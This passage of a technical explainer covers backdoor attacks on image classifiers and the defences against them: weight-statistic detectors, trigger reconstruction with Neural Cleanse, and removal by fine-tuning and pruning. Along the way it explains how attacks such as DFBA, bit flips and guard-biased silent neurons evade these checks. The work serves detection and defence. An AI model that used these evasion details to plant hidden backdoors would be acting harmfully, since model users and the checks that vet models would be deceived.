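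The detector DFBScanner combines up to 62 statistics for each class, including the average weight, the bias, the variance and the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). It averages the chosen statistics into one score per class and compares these scores with the average profile of clean models. If the two differ too much, it flags the model and identifies the class with the highest score as the target.

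The researchers used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the statistics and thresholds. On a separate set of 382 clean and 4,320 backdoored models, DFBScanner detected 97.2 percent of the backdoors and flagged 4.2 percent of the clean models, taking about a millisecond per model. The average-weight score of Fields and colleagues detected 64 percent of the backdoors on a smaller test set and flagged 11 percent of the clean models.

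A related detector, HTell, sends random activations into the network's final layers and records which class the layers favor. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that HTell detected 99.0 percent of 4,850 backdoored models and flagged 2.1 percent of 426 clean ones. HTell scores the responses without reading the weights, but for a single linear layer this is closely related to analyzing the weights. If every activation is a random number between 0 and 1, a class's average logit is its bias plus half the sum of its weights, so a class with a high average weight has the highest logit more often. If the activations instead follow a bell curve around zero, the average logit equals the bias, and the spread around that average is proportional to the norm of the class's weights. A class with an unusually large norm therefore gets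 very high logits more often than other classes.

### Direct edits in the last layer

Fields and colleagues tested only backdoors inserted at least partly by training. The tests of DFBScanner and HTell also included 40 models with backdoors from bit flips and 64 models with DFBA, the handcrafted backdoor of Cao and colleagues that takes over one neuron per layer. The table shows how many backdoored models each method detected.

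| Backdoor and network | Average weight per class | DFBScanner | HTell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | 24 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| DFBA, ResNet-18 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| DFBA, VGG-16 | 1 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

Neither DFBScanner nor HTell flagged any clean models in these tests. Both kinds of direct edit therefore left traces in the final layers, although DFBA uses no gradient descent. This makes sense because DFBA connects its path to the target logit with a positive weight and to all other logits with negative ones, which raises the target class relative to the rest, as poisoned training does.

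The two networks may differ because the method averages each class's weights. The last layer of ResNet-18 has 512 weights per class, while that of a standard VGG-16 has 4,096. Suppose DFBA raises one weight of the target class by 10 and lowers the corresponding weight of every other class by 10. The gap between the target class's average and the others grows by 0.04 in ResNet-18 but by only 0.005 in VGG-16, where normal differences between classes could easily hide it.

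For bit flips, Yu, Fang and colleagues found that the norm was enough to identify the target class, but the average was not. Flips that raise one weight by 1 and lower another by 1 leave the average unchanged, but in a class with 512 weights of size 0.05, they increase the norm from 1.1 to 1.8.

These results don't show that handcrafted backdoors are generally easy to find. Neither DFBA nor the bit-flip attacks are designed to keep the last layer normal, and neither detector was tested on the backdoors of Hong and colleagues, who limited the size of their edits. Learned backdoors can also escape detection. When researchers took the last layer from a clean model and kept it fixed during poisoned training, DFBScanner detected only 12 percent of the backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 percent on traffic signs, and HTell detected 11 and 5 percent. The backdoor and its trace had moved to earlier layers,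 and HTell detected 92 and 89 percent once its random activations entered one block earlier.

It is unclear how much this evasion weakens the attack or lowers clean accuracy. In the tests of DFBScanner, it reduced the attack success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points and clean accuracy by more than 2 points. In the tests of HTell, the success rate rose by half a point and clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point, so a backdoor hidden from the last layer may still work well.

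### Detectors trained on other models

A defender can train a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones instead of choosing a statistic in advance. Each training example is an entire neural network labeled "clean" or "backdoored". An early detector of this kind, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), sends the same inputs to every model and trains a classifier on the outputs. During training, it also adjusts the inputs to make the outputs more informative. Like HTell, it examines behavior and doesn't read the weights directly.

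The TrojAI program also produced linear classifiers that work on the weights themselves. Such a classifier computes

score = c + a_1 θ_1 + a_2 θ_2 + … + a_n θ_n

where θ_1 to θ_n are the model's parameters, or a selection of them, and the constant c and the coefficients a_1 to a_n come from training on the example models. A high score means that the model resembles the backdoored examples more than the clean ones.

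This works only if the same parameter has a similar role in every model. If you swap two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes the same function, but the linear score changes because the weights are now in different positions. Networks trained from different random starting points usually have their neurons in unrelated orders. The problem is smaller when all models started as copies of one pretrained network, or when the defender first sorts the neurons into a common order. The last layer is also easier to compare across models because its outputs always correspond to the same classes.

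The classifier can also learn a difference between clean and backdoored models that is unrelated to the backdoor. It may have millions of coefficients and only a few hundred or thousand example models, so many combinations of weights will separate the two groups by accident. If the backdoored examples were trained more than the clean ones, for instance, the classifier may learn to recognize longer training. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis worked best on smaller models for which the defender had a reference set. It became much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. Methods that worked for images often did poorly on language, and the teams had to work hard to adapt them.

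A detector trained on examples learns what separates the clean networks from the backdoored ones, so it can recognize a new type of backdoor only if that type changes the weights in a similar way. Tests of DFBScanner give some evidence of how well such detectors handle new types, since it also relies on examples to choose its statistics and thresholds. When the researchers chose these using only a random half of the attacks, detection across all attacks fell from 91.2 to 88.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and by between 1 and 2 percentage points on traffic signs and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. These losses are small, but the attacks left out also inserted backdoors by training, so the test did not cover handcrafted backdoors.

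DFBA was a harder test for HTell because Yu, Yin and colleagues kept the settings from their main benchmark, which contained only learned backdoors. HTell still detected all 64 handcrafted backdoors. For bit flips, they chose new settings using 10 clean and 5 backdoored models with 8-bit weights. Detection can therefore carry over from learned to handcrafted backdoors when both make the final layers favor the target class, but it may not carry over to an edit that spreads small changes across earlier layers.

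A defender can try to include every type of backdoor in the training set. TrojAI's methods for inserting triggers included poisoning data, manipulating weights directly, and changing the architecture. But a training set can contain only known attacks, and the classifier may miss even those. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes one construction whose backdoored weights can't be distinguished from clean ones without solving a version of sparse PCA that researchers believe is computationally infeasible.

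A detector can also learn only what clean models look like and flag anything unusual. This avoids assumptions about the backdoor but requires a representative collection of clean models. BARBIE, an earlier detector that uses clean models to set its limits, flagged 59 percent of the clean models in the DFBScanner tests. Yu, Fang and colleagues suspect this happened because the clean models were trained separately from different random starting points.

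Comparing downloaded models with one another can partly replace a trusted reference set. DFBScanner still detected 51 of 54 backdoors and flagged none of the 382 clean models when it based its normal profile on a collection with up to three backdoored models for each combination of architecture and dataset. The approach requires most of the collection to be clean, and it doesn't help someone who has only one model to check.

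### Neurons that react to the trigger

A backdoor can also stand out in the middle of the network. The trigger-activated change, or TAC, measures how strongly a neuron or channel reacts to the trigger. For channel k, it is

TAC_k = (1/N) Σ ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x')‖

where the sum covers N clean images, f_k(x) is the channel's output for image x, and x' is the same image with the trigger. The double bars denote the norm of the difference. For a single neuron, this is simply how far the activation moves.

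The neurons on the DFBA path, for example, output zero on a clean image, so each neuron's TAC is its activation when the trigger is present. A TAC of 0.5 at the switch grows to 121.5 after five layers that each triple the signal, so the path stands out more in deeper layers.

Learned backdoors can produce conspicuous neurons too. In a study of stealthiness in parameter space, Xu and colleagues examined 12 attacks that try to hide the trigger in the image or its effect on the network's internal features. The poisoned models still contained prominent neurons closely tied to the backdoor, which are natural targets for pruning. Xu and colleagues used this finding to design Grond, an attack that limits how prominent these neurons become while the network learns the backdoor.

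TAC isn't a practical detection method, because computing it requires the true trigger, and a defender who had that could simply test the model. The channel Lipschitz bound replaces the trigger with a worst case. It measures the most that a channel's output can change for a given change in its input. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w_k, any two inputs u and v satisfy

|f_k(u) − f_k(v)| ≤ ‖w_k‖ ‖u − v‖

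because the ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. The bound for the neuron is therefore the norm of its incoming weights. For a convolutional channel, the usual calculation arranges the filter's weights as a matrix and takes the largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. If the network rescales the channel's output afterwards, the calculation multiplies the bound by the same factor. A defender then looks for channels whose bound is far above the average for their layer.

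The inequality also relates the bound to TAC, because a neuron's TAC can't exceed the norm of its weights multiplied by the average change that the trigger causes in its input. A high TAC therefore requires large weights, a large change arriving from the previous layer, or both. But a high bound doesn't prove that a backdoor exists, because a neuron may need large weights for the normal task.

On the DFBA path, a neuron with a single incoming weight of 3 has a bound of 3, while an ordinary neuron with 512 weights of size 0.05 has a bound of about 1.1. The amplifying neurons could therefore stand out. The first-layer switch, which recognizes the trigger, probably wouldn't, because DFBA sets all its weights outside the trigger area to zero, which reduces its norm.

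The bound can also detect edits that pass the histogram test. Hong and colleagues kept each weight within the existing range of its layer, but this constrains the norm of a whole filter less tightly. If all 25 weights in a 5 by 5 filter are at the layer's maximum and a typical weight is a third of that size, the filter's norm is three times the usual value, even though no single weight is an outlier. Whether one of their filters would stand out depends on how strongly they scaled it.

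### Comparing a model with its original

All these methods have to estimate what a clean model would look like. Someone with a trusted copy of the original can compare the two models directly. If an attacker downloads a public model, edits it and uploads it again, subtracting the original weights from the new ones reveals every parameter that changed. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, is enough to show that the file has changed, if the user gets the correct hash from a trustworthy source.

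Hong and colleagues also gave their hypothetical defender a clean model, but they compared only the distributions of the weights. If an attacker swaps a weight of 0.1 with a weight of −0.1, the histogram stays the same, but comparing individual weights exposes both changes. This comparison would also have exposed the backdoor in the age classifier, where the target class's average weight rose from an unusually low starting point. Making smaller edits doesn't help the attacker avoid detection by this method, because any change makes the files differ.

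The comparison doesn't show what an edit does, though the pattern of changes can provide clues. Fine-tuning for a new task and converting the weights to a smaller number format also change the weights, usually nearly all of them. In contrast, the 84 bit flips of Rakin and colleagues change at most 84 weights, and DFBA rewrites only the connections around its path. Ordinary fine-tuning would be unlikely to produce such isolated changes. But if an attacker fine-tunes the model after editing it, the edit is mixed in with changes across the whole network.

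Often there is no clean copy of the weights to compare against. A service that trains a model for a customer can edit it before anyone else receives a copy. The customer could repeat the training, but Hong and colleagues point out that training is highly random, even at the hardware level, so the weights would differ even if the service had not edited the model. An original copy does not help if it already contained a backdoor. Bit flips in a running system are easier to detect this way, because the operator normally has the file that the system loaded and can compare the memory with it.

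Hong and colleagues suggest that a supplier could instead prove cryptographically that the weights came from the prescribed training procedure, although they consider this difficult with current techniques. Such a proof would rule out edits made after training, but not a backdoor learned from a prescribed dataset that was already poisoned, because the supplier would have followed the procedure correctly.

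## Finding backdoors by reconstructing the trigger

Weight analysis works only if the defender looks in the right part of the network for the right kind of change. *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020) describes an early attempt that failed for this reason. The method was to find the last-layer weights that would change most if training continued on clean images alone, then check whether they led to one class. Most of them led to the target class in a poisoned digit classifier, but in a poisoned traffic-sign classifier they were scattered over other classes, partly because the trigger lowered the other logits instead of raising the target's.

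Trigger reconstruction avoids this problem because it tests only the model's behavior. No matter how a backdoor works internally, adding some pattern to nearly any image makes the model assign it to the target class, and a defender can search for that pattern. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and others.

### How Neural Cleanse works

The defender treats each class in turn as the possible target. For a class t, the program searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ that minimize

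loss(t, f(x')) + λ · (sum of all values in m)

over a set of clean images, where x' is the image with the pattern applied, as in the formula for the attacker's trigger. The first term is the cross-entropy with t as the label, so it is small when the model assigns the altered images to t. The second term contains the L1 norm of the mask, which serves as the size of the pattern. The constant λ determines how heavily size counts.

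Suppose λ is 0.01. A pattern of size 40 with a loss of 0.05 scores 0.45, while a pattern of size 16 with a loss of 0.06 scores 0.22, so the search selects the smaller pattern although it works slightly less well. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the final pattern works on more than 99 percent of the images.

An attacker's mask usually contains only zeros and ones, but the search also allows values in between so that gradient descent can change the mask gradually. A value of 0.5 mixes the original pixel and the pattern equally. The model's weights stay fixed during the search.

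The result is one pattern per class. In a clean model, a pattern that makes the model classify every digit as a 4 has to overcome the strokes of the other digits, so it tends to be large. In a model with a backdoor, the pattern for the target class need not be larger than the attacker's trigger.

To decide whether a pattern is unusually small, Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

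MAD stands for median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median.

For example, suppose a model has ten classes whose patterns have sizes 18, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 97.5. The distances from it are 79.5, 17.5, 12.5, 7.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5 and 22.5, and their median is 12.5. The denominator is therefore 18.5, and the class with size 18 has an index of 79.5 / 18.5, or about 4.3. Neural Cleanse flags this class as the target of a backdoor.

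If the smallest pattern has size 70 instead of 18, the median and the MAD stay the same, but the index falls to 27.5 / 18.5, or about 1.5. Neural Cleanse then misses the backdoor, even though the target class still has the smallest pattern. With this median and MAD, it detects the backdoor only if the pattern is smaller than about 60.

Yao reports results for six models with backdoors. Four came from ordinary data poisoning and two from the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to activate particular neurons strongly and then retrains the model. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The table compares the size of each trigger with the size of the pattern that Neural Cleanse found.

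| Model | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the reconstructed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces (Trojan Attack, square) | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces (Trojan Attack, watermark) | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the four poisoned models, the pattern appeared in the same place as the trigger but lacked some of its pixels or had different colors. In the two Trojan Attack models, it appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different. All six patterns still worked at least 97.5 percent of the time. An unusually small pattern is therefore evidence of a backdoor, but it may not reveal what the attacker's trigger looks like.

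The method can also flag classes that the backdoor doesn't target. In the backdoored YouTube Face model, which distinguishes 1,283 people, it flagged the target class and 23 others. The full search on this model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours when it stopped early for unpromising classes.

Researchers still use Neural Cleanse to test new attacks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on backdoors in pretrained vision encoders, uses a version that adds a third term to the search to discourage scattered masks. This version still compares mask sizes using the MAD.

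### Large and unreliable triggers

In the MNIST test described earlier, Neural Cleanse detected at most 10 percent of the handcrafted models once the checkerboard trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels. Hong and colleagues don't report results for a poisoned model with the same trigger, so the test can't show whether handcrafting affected detection.

Yao found that Neural Cleanse could detect triggers covering up to 18 percent of the image in poisoned MNIST models. A 12 by 12 trigger covers 144 of 784 pixels, or 18.4 percent, so detection failed at almost the same trigger size for learned and handcrafted backdoors. The comparison isn't exact, because Yao's network had convolutional layers and Hong's team used a fully connected one, but the results give no reason to think that handcrafting made the backdoor harder to detect.

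The largest detectable trigger depends on the task. On traffic signs, detection failed for poisoned models once the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19 percent of the image. On YouTube Face, Neural Cleanse found triggers covering as much as 39 percent of the image. Yao explains that a model with more classes usually needs larger patterns to send every image to a class without a backdoor, so even a large trigger is still noticeably smaller than those patterns.

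An unreliable trigger, like the 8 by 8 one in Hong's test, also makes detection harder, because the search has to add pixels until its pattern works on 99 percent of the images. For a 4 by 4 trigger, Hong and colleagues mention a 46 percent reduction in the attack success rate, so the attack would work only slightly more than half the time. A defender could lower the 99 percent requirement. Yao found that detection was not sensitive to this setting, but neither study tried a lower value on an unreliable handcrafted backdoor.

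Neural Cleanse also works less well when a model has several target classes, because small patterns are then no longer rare. It could handle up to three target classes out of ten on MNIST and up to eight out of 43 on traffic signs. The search still found the right patterns in the traffic-sign models, so a person looking at them might have recognized the triggers. If a trigger works only on images of one class, the defender has to search each pair of original and target classes separately, which means 90 searches for ten classes. Yao detected one such backdoor on MNIST this way.

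### Reusing reconstructed patches as triggers

For a closer comparison, Hong and colleagues reconstructed triggers from both poisoned and handcrafted models. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for making adversarial examples. PGD changes an image step by step in the direction that most increases the model's loss, while keeping the total change within a set limit. They ran 100 steps on each of 16 test images per model. For the convolutional networks, they added a denoiser to keep PGD from finding changes too faint for a person to see.

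They then cut a 4 by 4 patch out of the altered images, pasted it onto every test image and measured how often the model classified the result as the target class. If PGD had recovered the trigger, the patch should work as one. The table gives the range of these rates across the trigger patterns they tried.

| Network | Dataset | Patches from poisoned models | Patches from handcrafted models |
|---|---|---|---|
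| Fully connected | SVHN | 70–97% | 18–19% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 44–91% | 13% |
| Convolutional | SVHN | 44–47% | 20–23% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 14–18% | 15–16% |

For the fully connected networks, PGD consistently recovered a working trigger from the poisoned models and almost nothing from the handcrafted ones. This is better evidence than the Neural Cleanse test that handcrafted backdoors are harder to find by reconstructing the trigger, because both kinds of model went through the same search and had triggers of the same size.

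The results for convolutional networks are less convincing. On SVHN the gap is only about 24 percentage points, and it may be smaller, since the rate for poisoned models is 44 to 47 percent in the paper's table but about 27 percent in its text. On CIFAR-10 the gap nearly disappears, but the search failed on both kinds of model, so this result doesn't show which backdoor is harder to find. The patches from the search scored 14 to 18 percent, and a useless patch would score about 10 percent because one in ten test images already belongs to the target class.

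The models also differed in more than how the backdoors were inserted. The handcrafted CIFAR-10 convolutional networks used optimized triggers, and Hong's team tried to conceal only the handcrafted backdoors. This concealment could explain some of the gap in the fully connected networks.

In a related test, Hong and colleagues checked whether ordinary adversarial examples reveal the target class. For each of two datasets, SVHN and CIFAR-10, they trained 20 clean models, then inserted backdoors into ten by poisoning and ten by hand. When PGD made a poisoned model misclassify an input, the wrong label was the target class more often than chance would explain. The handcrafted models had no such bias. A defender could use this bias to detect backdoors without reconstructing a trigger, but would find only the learned ones.

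### Whether silent neurons stall the search

Hong and colleagues' intuition is that poisoning creates a broad region of low loss around the trigger, which a search over input patterns easily reaches, while handcrafting creates a narrow region that the search tends to miss. The way they built their backdoors suggests a more specific explanation.

A gradient-based search can only follow changes that affect the output. When a ReLU neuron outputs zero, a small change to the image usually leaves its output at zero, so the gradient through that neuron is also zero. For example, the trigger of the two-pixel backdoor is a black first pixel and a white second pixel. Suppose an image has x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3, which makes the input to the second neuron −1.0. Darkening the first pixel to 0.7 brings the image closer to the trigger and raises this input to −0.9, but the neuron still outputs zero and the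 target logit doesn't change, so the gradient doesn't guide the search toward the trigger.

Now suppose the image starts at x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.9. The backdoor is already partly active and adds 2 to the target logit. Darkening the first pixel to 0.1 adds another 1, so gradient descent will keep darkening it. The search succeeds only if it starts close enough to the trigger or happens to come that close for another reason.

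Lowered biases protect Hong's backdoors from fine-tuning. They keep the selected neurons mostly at zero on clean images, which would also block the gradients that a search for the trigger needs.

Learned backdoors seem to be less silent. In the poisoned models, Yao identified the 1 percent of neurons in the second-to-last layer that reacted most to the trigger. Their average activation was 4.74 on images with the trigger and 1.19 on clean images in the MNIST model, and 304 and 43 in the traffic-sign model. At least some of these neurons were therefore active on clean images, so a search could make progress by increasing their output. The reconstructed patterns also worked with pixels missing, which suggests that a partial trigger partly activates a learned backdoor.

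Accuracy under attack offers some further support. Hong and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD against each model and measured the share of altered test images it still classified correctly. Convolutional CIFAR-10 networks classified 15 percent correctly with learned backdoors and 61 to 62 percent with handcrafted ones. For fully connected SVHN networks, the figures were 13 percent and 37 to 39 percent. If PGD gets poor gradients from a handcrafted model, it will find fewer adversarial examples, and the model will appear more robust than it is, an effect called gradient masking.

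But the link between these results and silent neurons is an inference, and there are several reasons to doubt it:

- The comparison has no clean models, so it can't show whether handcrafting raised the accuracy under attack or poisoning lowered it. The bias toward the target class suggests that poisoning made the models easier to fool.
- PGD can push an image into any wrong class and doesn't need the backdoor to do so. The attacker edits only 3 to 10 percent of the neurons in each fully connected layer, so gradients should still flow through the rest.
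- The two sets of results don't line up. The gap in accuracy under attack was largest for convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, where reconstruction worked about equally badly on both kinds of model.

A researcher could test the explanation by building the same handcrafted backdoor with and without the lowered biases and running the same search on both. They could also replace each ReLU, during the search only, with a function that has a small slope below zero. If the search then found the trigger, the silent neurons would be the likely cause of the earlier failure, and the defender would also have a better search.

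### Triggers that are not patches

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger replaces a limited number of pixels. Some attacks instead change the whole image slightly. WaNet, for example, warps the image too little for people to notice. The mask for such a trigger has to cover every pixel, so its size no longer reveals the backdoor.

FeatureRE moves part of the search from pixels to the network's internal features. Xu and colleagues explain that many backdoors produce features clearly separate from those of clean images, even when the change to the image is hard to see. FeatureRE uses this separation as a constraint when it reconstructs the trigger, so the trigger doesn't have to be a small patch. UNICORN generalizes the idea by adding a function that transforms the image into another representation. It can then search for triggers that are simple in that representation but complicated to describe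 as pixel changes, such as reducing the number of color levels.

A wider search can also find more false triggers, because a sufficiently flexible transformation can turn any image into any class without a backdoor. Xu and colleagues report that UNICORN had a high false positive rate in their tests and tended to flag every class as the target, even in models trained only on clean data. FeatureRE can instead miss real backdoors, because its constraint no longer helps when the backdoor's features blend in with those of clean images. Xu and colleagues suggest this is why it found none of the learned backdoors made with Grond.

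Neither method was available when Hong's team tested their handcrafted backdoors. FeatureRE might do better than Neural Cleanse on them, because the handcrafting procedure is designed to separate the activations of clean and triggered images. But FeatureRE would still have to find an input that produces the separated features, so silent neurons could stall its search too.

### The claim that DFBA can't be found

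Cao and colleagues make the strongest claim about evading reconstruction. They say they can prove that neither Neural Cleanse nor MNTD, the detector that classifies models by their outputs, can detect DFBA, their backdoor with one neuron per layer. In the conference version's abstract, they add that this holds "under mild assumptions".

The structure of DFBA makes the claim plausible. Unless an image nearly matches the trigger, the switch in the first layer is zero and the path has no effect, so the network's outputs and gradients match those of a network without a backdoor. If no image in the search activates the switch, Neural Cleanse will take the same steps and find the same patterns in both networks. The same reasoning applies to MNTD if none of its test inputs activates the switch.

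An unusually small pattern can still exist. The attacker's trigger may cover only 16 pixels and sends every image to the target class, so a search that tried every possible pattern would find it. The argument is only about what gradients can reveal, and it depends on the search never coming close to the trigger. Clean images almost never activate the switch, but Neural Cleanse alters the images as it searches. If a pattern brought the trigger area close enough to activate the switch, the gradient would suddenly point straight at the trigger. A random pattern is very unlikely to do this, but Neural Cleanse doesn't choose its patterns at random.

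Xu and colleagues provide some independent evidence from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They tested two methods that search for harmful changes to the input and then train the model to resist them. BTI-DBF(U) reconstructs triggers with a separate generator network, while I-BAU looks for any small changes that mislead the model. DFBA's attack success rate was still 100 percent after each method. Ordinary fine-tuning, which involves no search, reduced it to about 10 percent, so the backdoor was removable. The two searches apparently never found anything close enough to its trigger.

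These tests measured removal, and a detector might notice a backdoor that a removal method leaves intact. Learned backdoors sometimes survived the same methods. After BTI-DBF(U), a backdoor whose trigger was a picture blended into the whole image also kept a success rate of 100 percent, while one with an ordinary patch fell to 13 percent. After I-BAU, the blended picture succeeded 9 percent of the time and the patch 76 percent. Of the 12 existing attacks compared, only DFBA remained at 100 percent after both methods.

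The sharp switch probably explains this better than the absence of training does. An attacker who poisons data could also try to train a backdoor that reacts only to the exact trigger, so a matched comparison would have to include such a model. A backdoor with a hidden trigger can still be detected in other ways. DFBScanner and HTell, which never reconstruct a trigger, detected all 64 DFBA backdoors in their tests.

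## Removing backdoors by fine-tuning and pruning

A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to remove one by fine-tuning or pruning, neither of which requires knowing the trigger. In a handcrafted backdoor, a neuron that stays at zero on clean images is hard to change by fine-tuning but easy to find by pruning.

### Why fine-tuning can't change a silent neuron

Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and inputs z from the previous layer. Its output is h = ReLU(w · z + b). For one training image, gradient descent changes the incoming weights by

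change in w = −η s g z

where η is the learning rate, s is the rate at which the loss would rise if h increased, and g is the slope of the ReLU. The slope is 1 if w · z + b is positive and 0 if it is negative. When the neuron is off, g is 0 and the image has no effect on the weights. A slightly different set of weights would still leave the output at zero, so the loss would be the same.

The neuron's outgoing weights don't change either. In the last layer, the update for the weight to class i is η (y_i − p_i) h, which is zero when h is zero. A neuron that stays off for every image in the fine-tuning set therefore keeps all its weights, no matter how many passes are made through the set.

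Fine-tuning on clean images can weaken the two-neuron backdoor described earlier if some of them activate its second neuron, h2, which adds 10 · h2 to the target logit. On a clean image with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the input to h2 is −1.5, so h2 outputs zero and its weights don't change. An image with the gray pixels x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.9 gives h2 an output of 0.2. Suppose this image belongs to another class, the network gives the target class a probability of 10 percent, and the learning rate is 0.01. The update lowers the outgoing weight by 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.0002. That is tiny compared with a weight of 10, but a thousand such images would lower the weight by 0.2 in each epoch. If the probabilities stayed the same, the weight would fall to 5 after 25 epochs. In practice the probabilities would fall too, which would make the updates smaller.

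Hong and colleagues use this effect deliberately. They lower a neuron's bias to keep it inactive on clean images, and they call this lowered bias the guard bias. They set it using a bell curve fitted to the neuron's clean activations. The curve's tail never reaches zero, so some clean images still activate the neuron. If the neuron switches on two standard deviations above its clean average, about 2.3 percent of clean images, or 230 out of 10,000, activate it and produce gradients.

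They apply the guard bias to the neurons before the last layer and argue that earlier layers don't need it, because no gradient flows back through a silent neuron. But an edited neuron in an earlier layer normally also feeds neurons the attacker didn't change, and gradients can reach it through those.

Hong and colleagues concede that fine-tuning always succeeds if it runs long enough, because it then amounts to training a model from scratch. This is plausible for neurons that clean images rarely activate, but less obvious for a neuron that they never activate, because fine-tuning starts from the attacker's weights and the clean images don't change that neuron's weights.

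### Pruning deletes silent neurons first

In 2018, Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed a defense called fine-pruning. The defender runs clean images through the model, ranks the neurons or filters in a late layer by their activation, and deletes the least active ones until clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount. The defender then fine-tunes the model to recover some of the lost accuracy. The method is based on the idea that a backdoor is likely to occupy neurons that clean images barely activate.

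A neuron that clean inputs never activate is the ideal target for pruning. The small MNIST network that both Hong and colleagues and Cao and colleagues attacked has one hidden layer of 32 neurons, so the whole DFBA path before the output layer is a single neuron. None of the 10,000 clean test images activates it. A defender who ranks the neurons by activation on those images will find it at the bottom of the list, perhaps next to a few others that the network never uses. Deleting it removes the backdoor and changes no prediction on those images.

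Pruning the neurons that are least active on clean images often works less well against learned backdoors. In the poisoned digit classifier that Wang, Yao and colleagues examined, for example, at least some of the backdoor neurons were also active on clean images, so pruning might not reach them until it had removed many useful neurons.

To resist both pruning and fine-tuning, Hong and colleagues treated the two parts of the network differently. In the convolutional layers, they avoided filters with low activations on clean images so that pruning would spare the ones they edited. In the fully connected layers, they made the edited neurons silent so that fine-tuning would not change them. Their own test of fine-pruning removed filters only from the last convolutional layer, so it did not prune the layers containing the silent neurons.

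### Handcrafted and poisoned models side by side

Hong and colleagues tested fine-tuning by training each backdoored model for five more epochs on the clean test set. The models formed twelve pairs, each with a poisoned and a handcrafted version for the same dataset, network and type of trigger. After fine-tuning, the handcrafted backdoor had the higher attack success rate in nine pairs, by 1 to 6 percentage points, and two pairs were tied. In the remaining pair, a CIFAR-10 network with a watermark across the image as the trigger, the attack success rate was 96 percent for the poisoned model and 92 percent for the handcrafted one.

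Fine-pruning deleted filters until clean accuracy had fallen by 5 percent. The table shows attack success rates after each defense for the convolutional networks tested with both.

| Dataset and trigger | Fine-tuning, poisoned | Fine-tuning, handcrafted | Fine-pruning, poisoned | Fine-pruning, handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 97% | 98% | 69% | 96% |
| SVHN, random pattern | 97% | 97% | 80% | 89% |
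| CIFAR-10, square | 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 82% | 88% | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 85% | 89% | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 96% | 92% | 98% | 81% |

None of these backdoors was removed. A model whose trigger still works 82 percent of the time is about as dangerous as one whose trigger works 88 percent of the time, so the fine-tuning test mainly shows that five epochs are too few to remove a backdoor. The differences between the two kinds of backdoor are small enough that different random seeds might reverse some of them.

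The fine-pruning results differ more, and in opposite directions on SVHN and CIFAR-10, probably because of how Hong and colleagues built the models. On SVHN, the handcrafted backdoors lost less than the poisoned ones. The researchers had already put the handcrafted filters through nearly the same test and replaced any that pruning removed, but they had not selected the poisoned models this way. On CIFAR-10, the handcrafted backdoors lost more than the poisoned ones. These models were not selected to survive pruning either. Their optimized triggers rely on how ordinary, unedited filters react, and the defender deletes some of those filters.

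The gap between 96 and 69 percent on SVHN therefore reflects how hard the attacker tried to hide the backdoor at least as much as how the attacker inserted it. A matched comparison would need a poisoner who also tests each model against pruning and keeps the ones whose backdoors survive.

Fine-tuning can even help the attacker. In some cases it restored the clean accuracy of the handcrafted models to that of the original network, while most of the backdoor remained. A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model could easily take the improved accuracy as a good sign.

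Hong and colleagues also tried two cruder defenses on their handcrafted models. Adding random noise to the parameters until clean accuracy fell by 5 percent left every attack success rate at 98 percent or higher. Clipping, which caps the largest weights, left the rates at 86 percent or higher. The main text gives "over 98%" for both defenses, but the appendix has the lower figure for clipping. The results are consistent with edits that are larger than the noise but within the layer's normal range. They don't show that handcrafted backdoors survive these defenses better than poisoned ones, because the researchers didn't run either defense on poisoned models.

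### Longer fine-tuning on MNIST

Cao and colleagues gave their own version of Hong's attack a harder test by fine-tuning the 32-neuron MNIST network for up to 50 epochs on all 60,000 training images. DFBA's attack success rate stayed high, but the Hong-style backdoor's declined over the epochs, as one would expect if a small share of clean images activates its neurons.

They then pruned up to 9 of the 32 hidden neurons (28 percent), and the Hong-style backdoor again weakened as they pruned more. This network has no convolutional filters, so the pruning had to affect the layer that the guard bias suppresses. The result is compatible with the high success rates that Hong and colleagues report after pruning convolutional filters, but it suggests that those rates depended on which layer the defender pruned. The copy of Hong's attack may also have been weaker than the original.

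DFBA also survived the pruning, but only in a modified form. Clean images then activate the path too, though much less than the trigger does, so the path's neuron no longer has the lowest activation. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could remove the unmodified backdoor by pruning.

### Nine defenses on the same network

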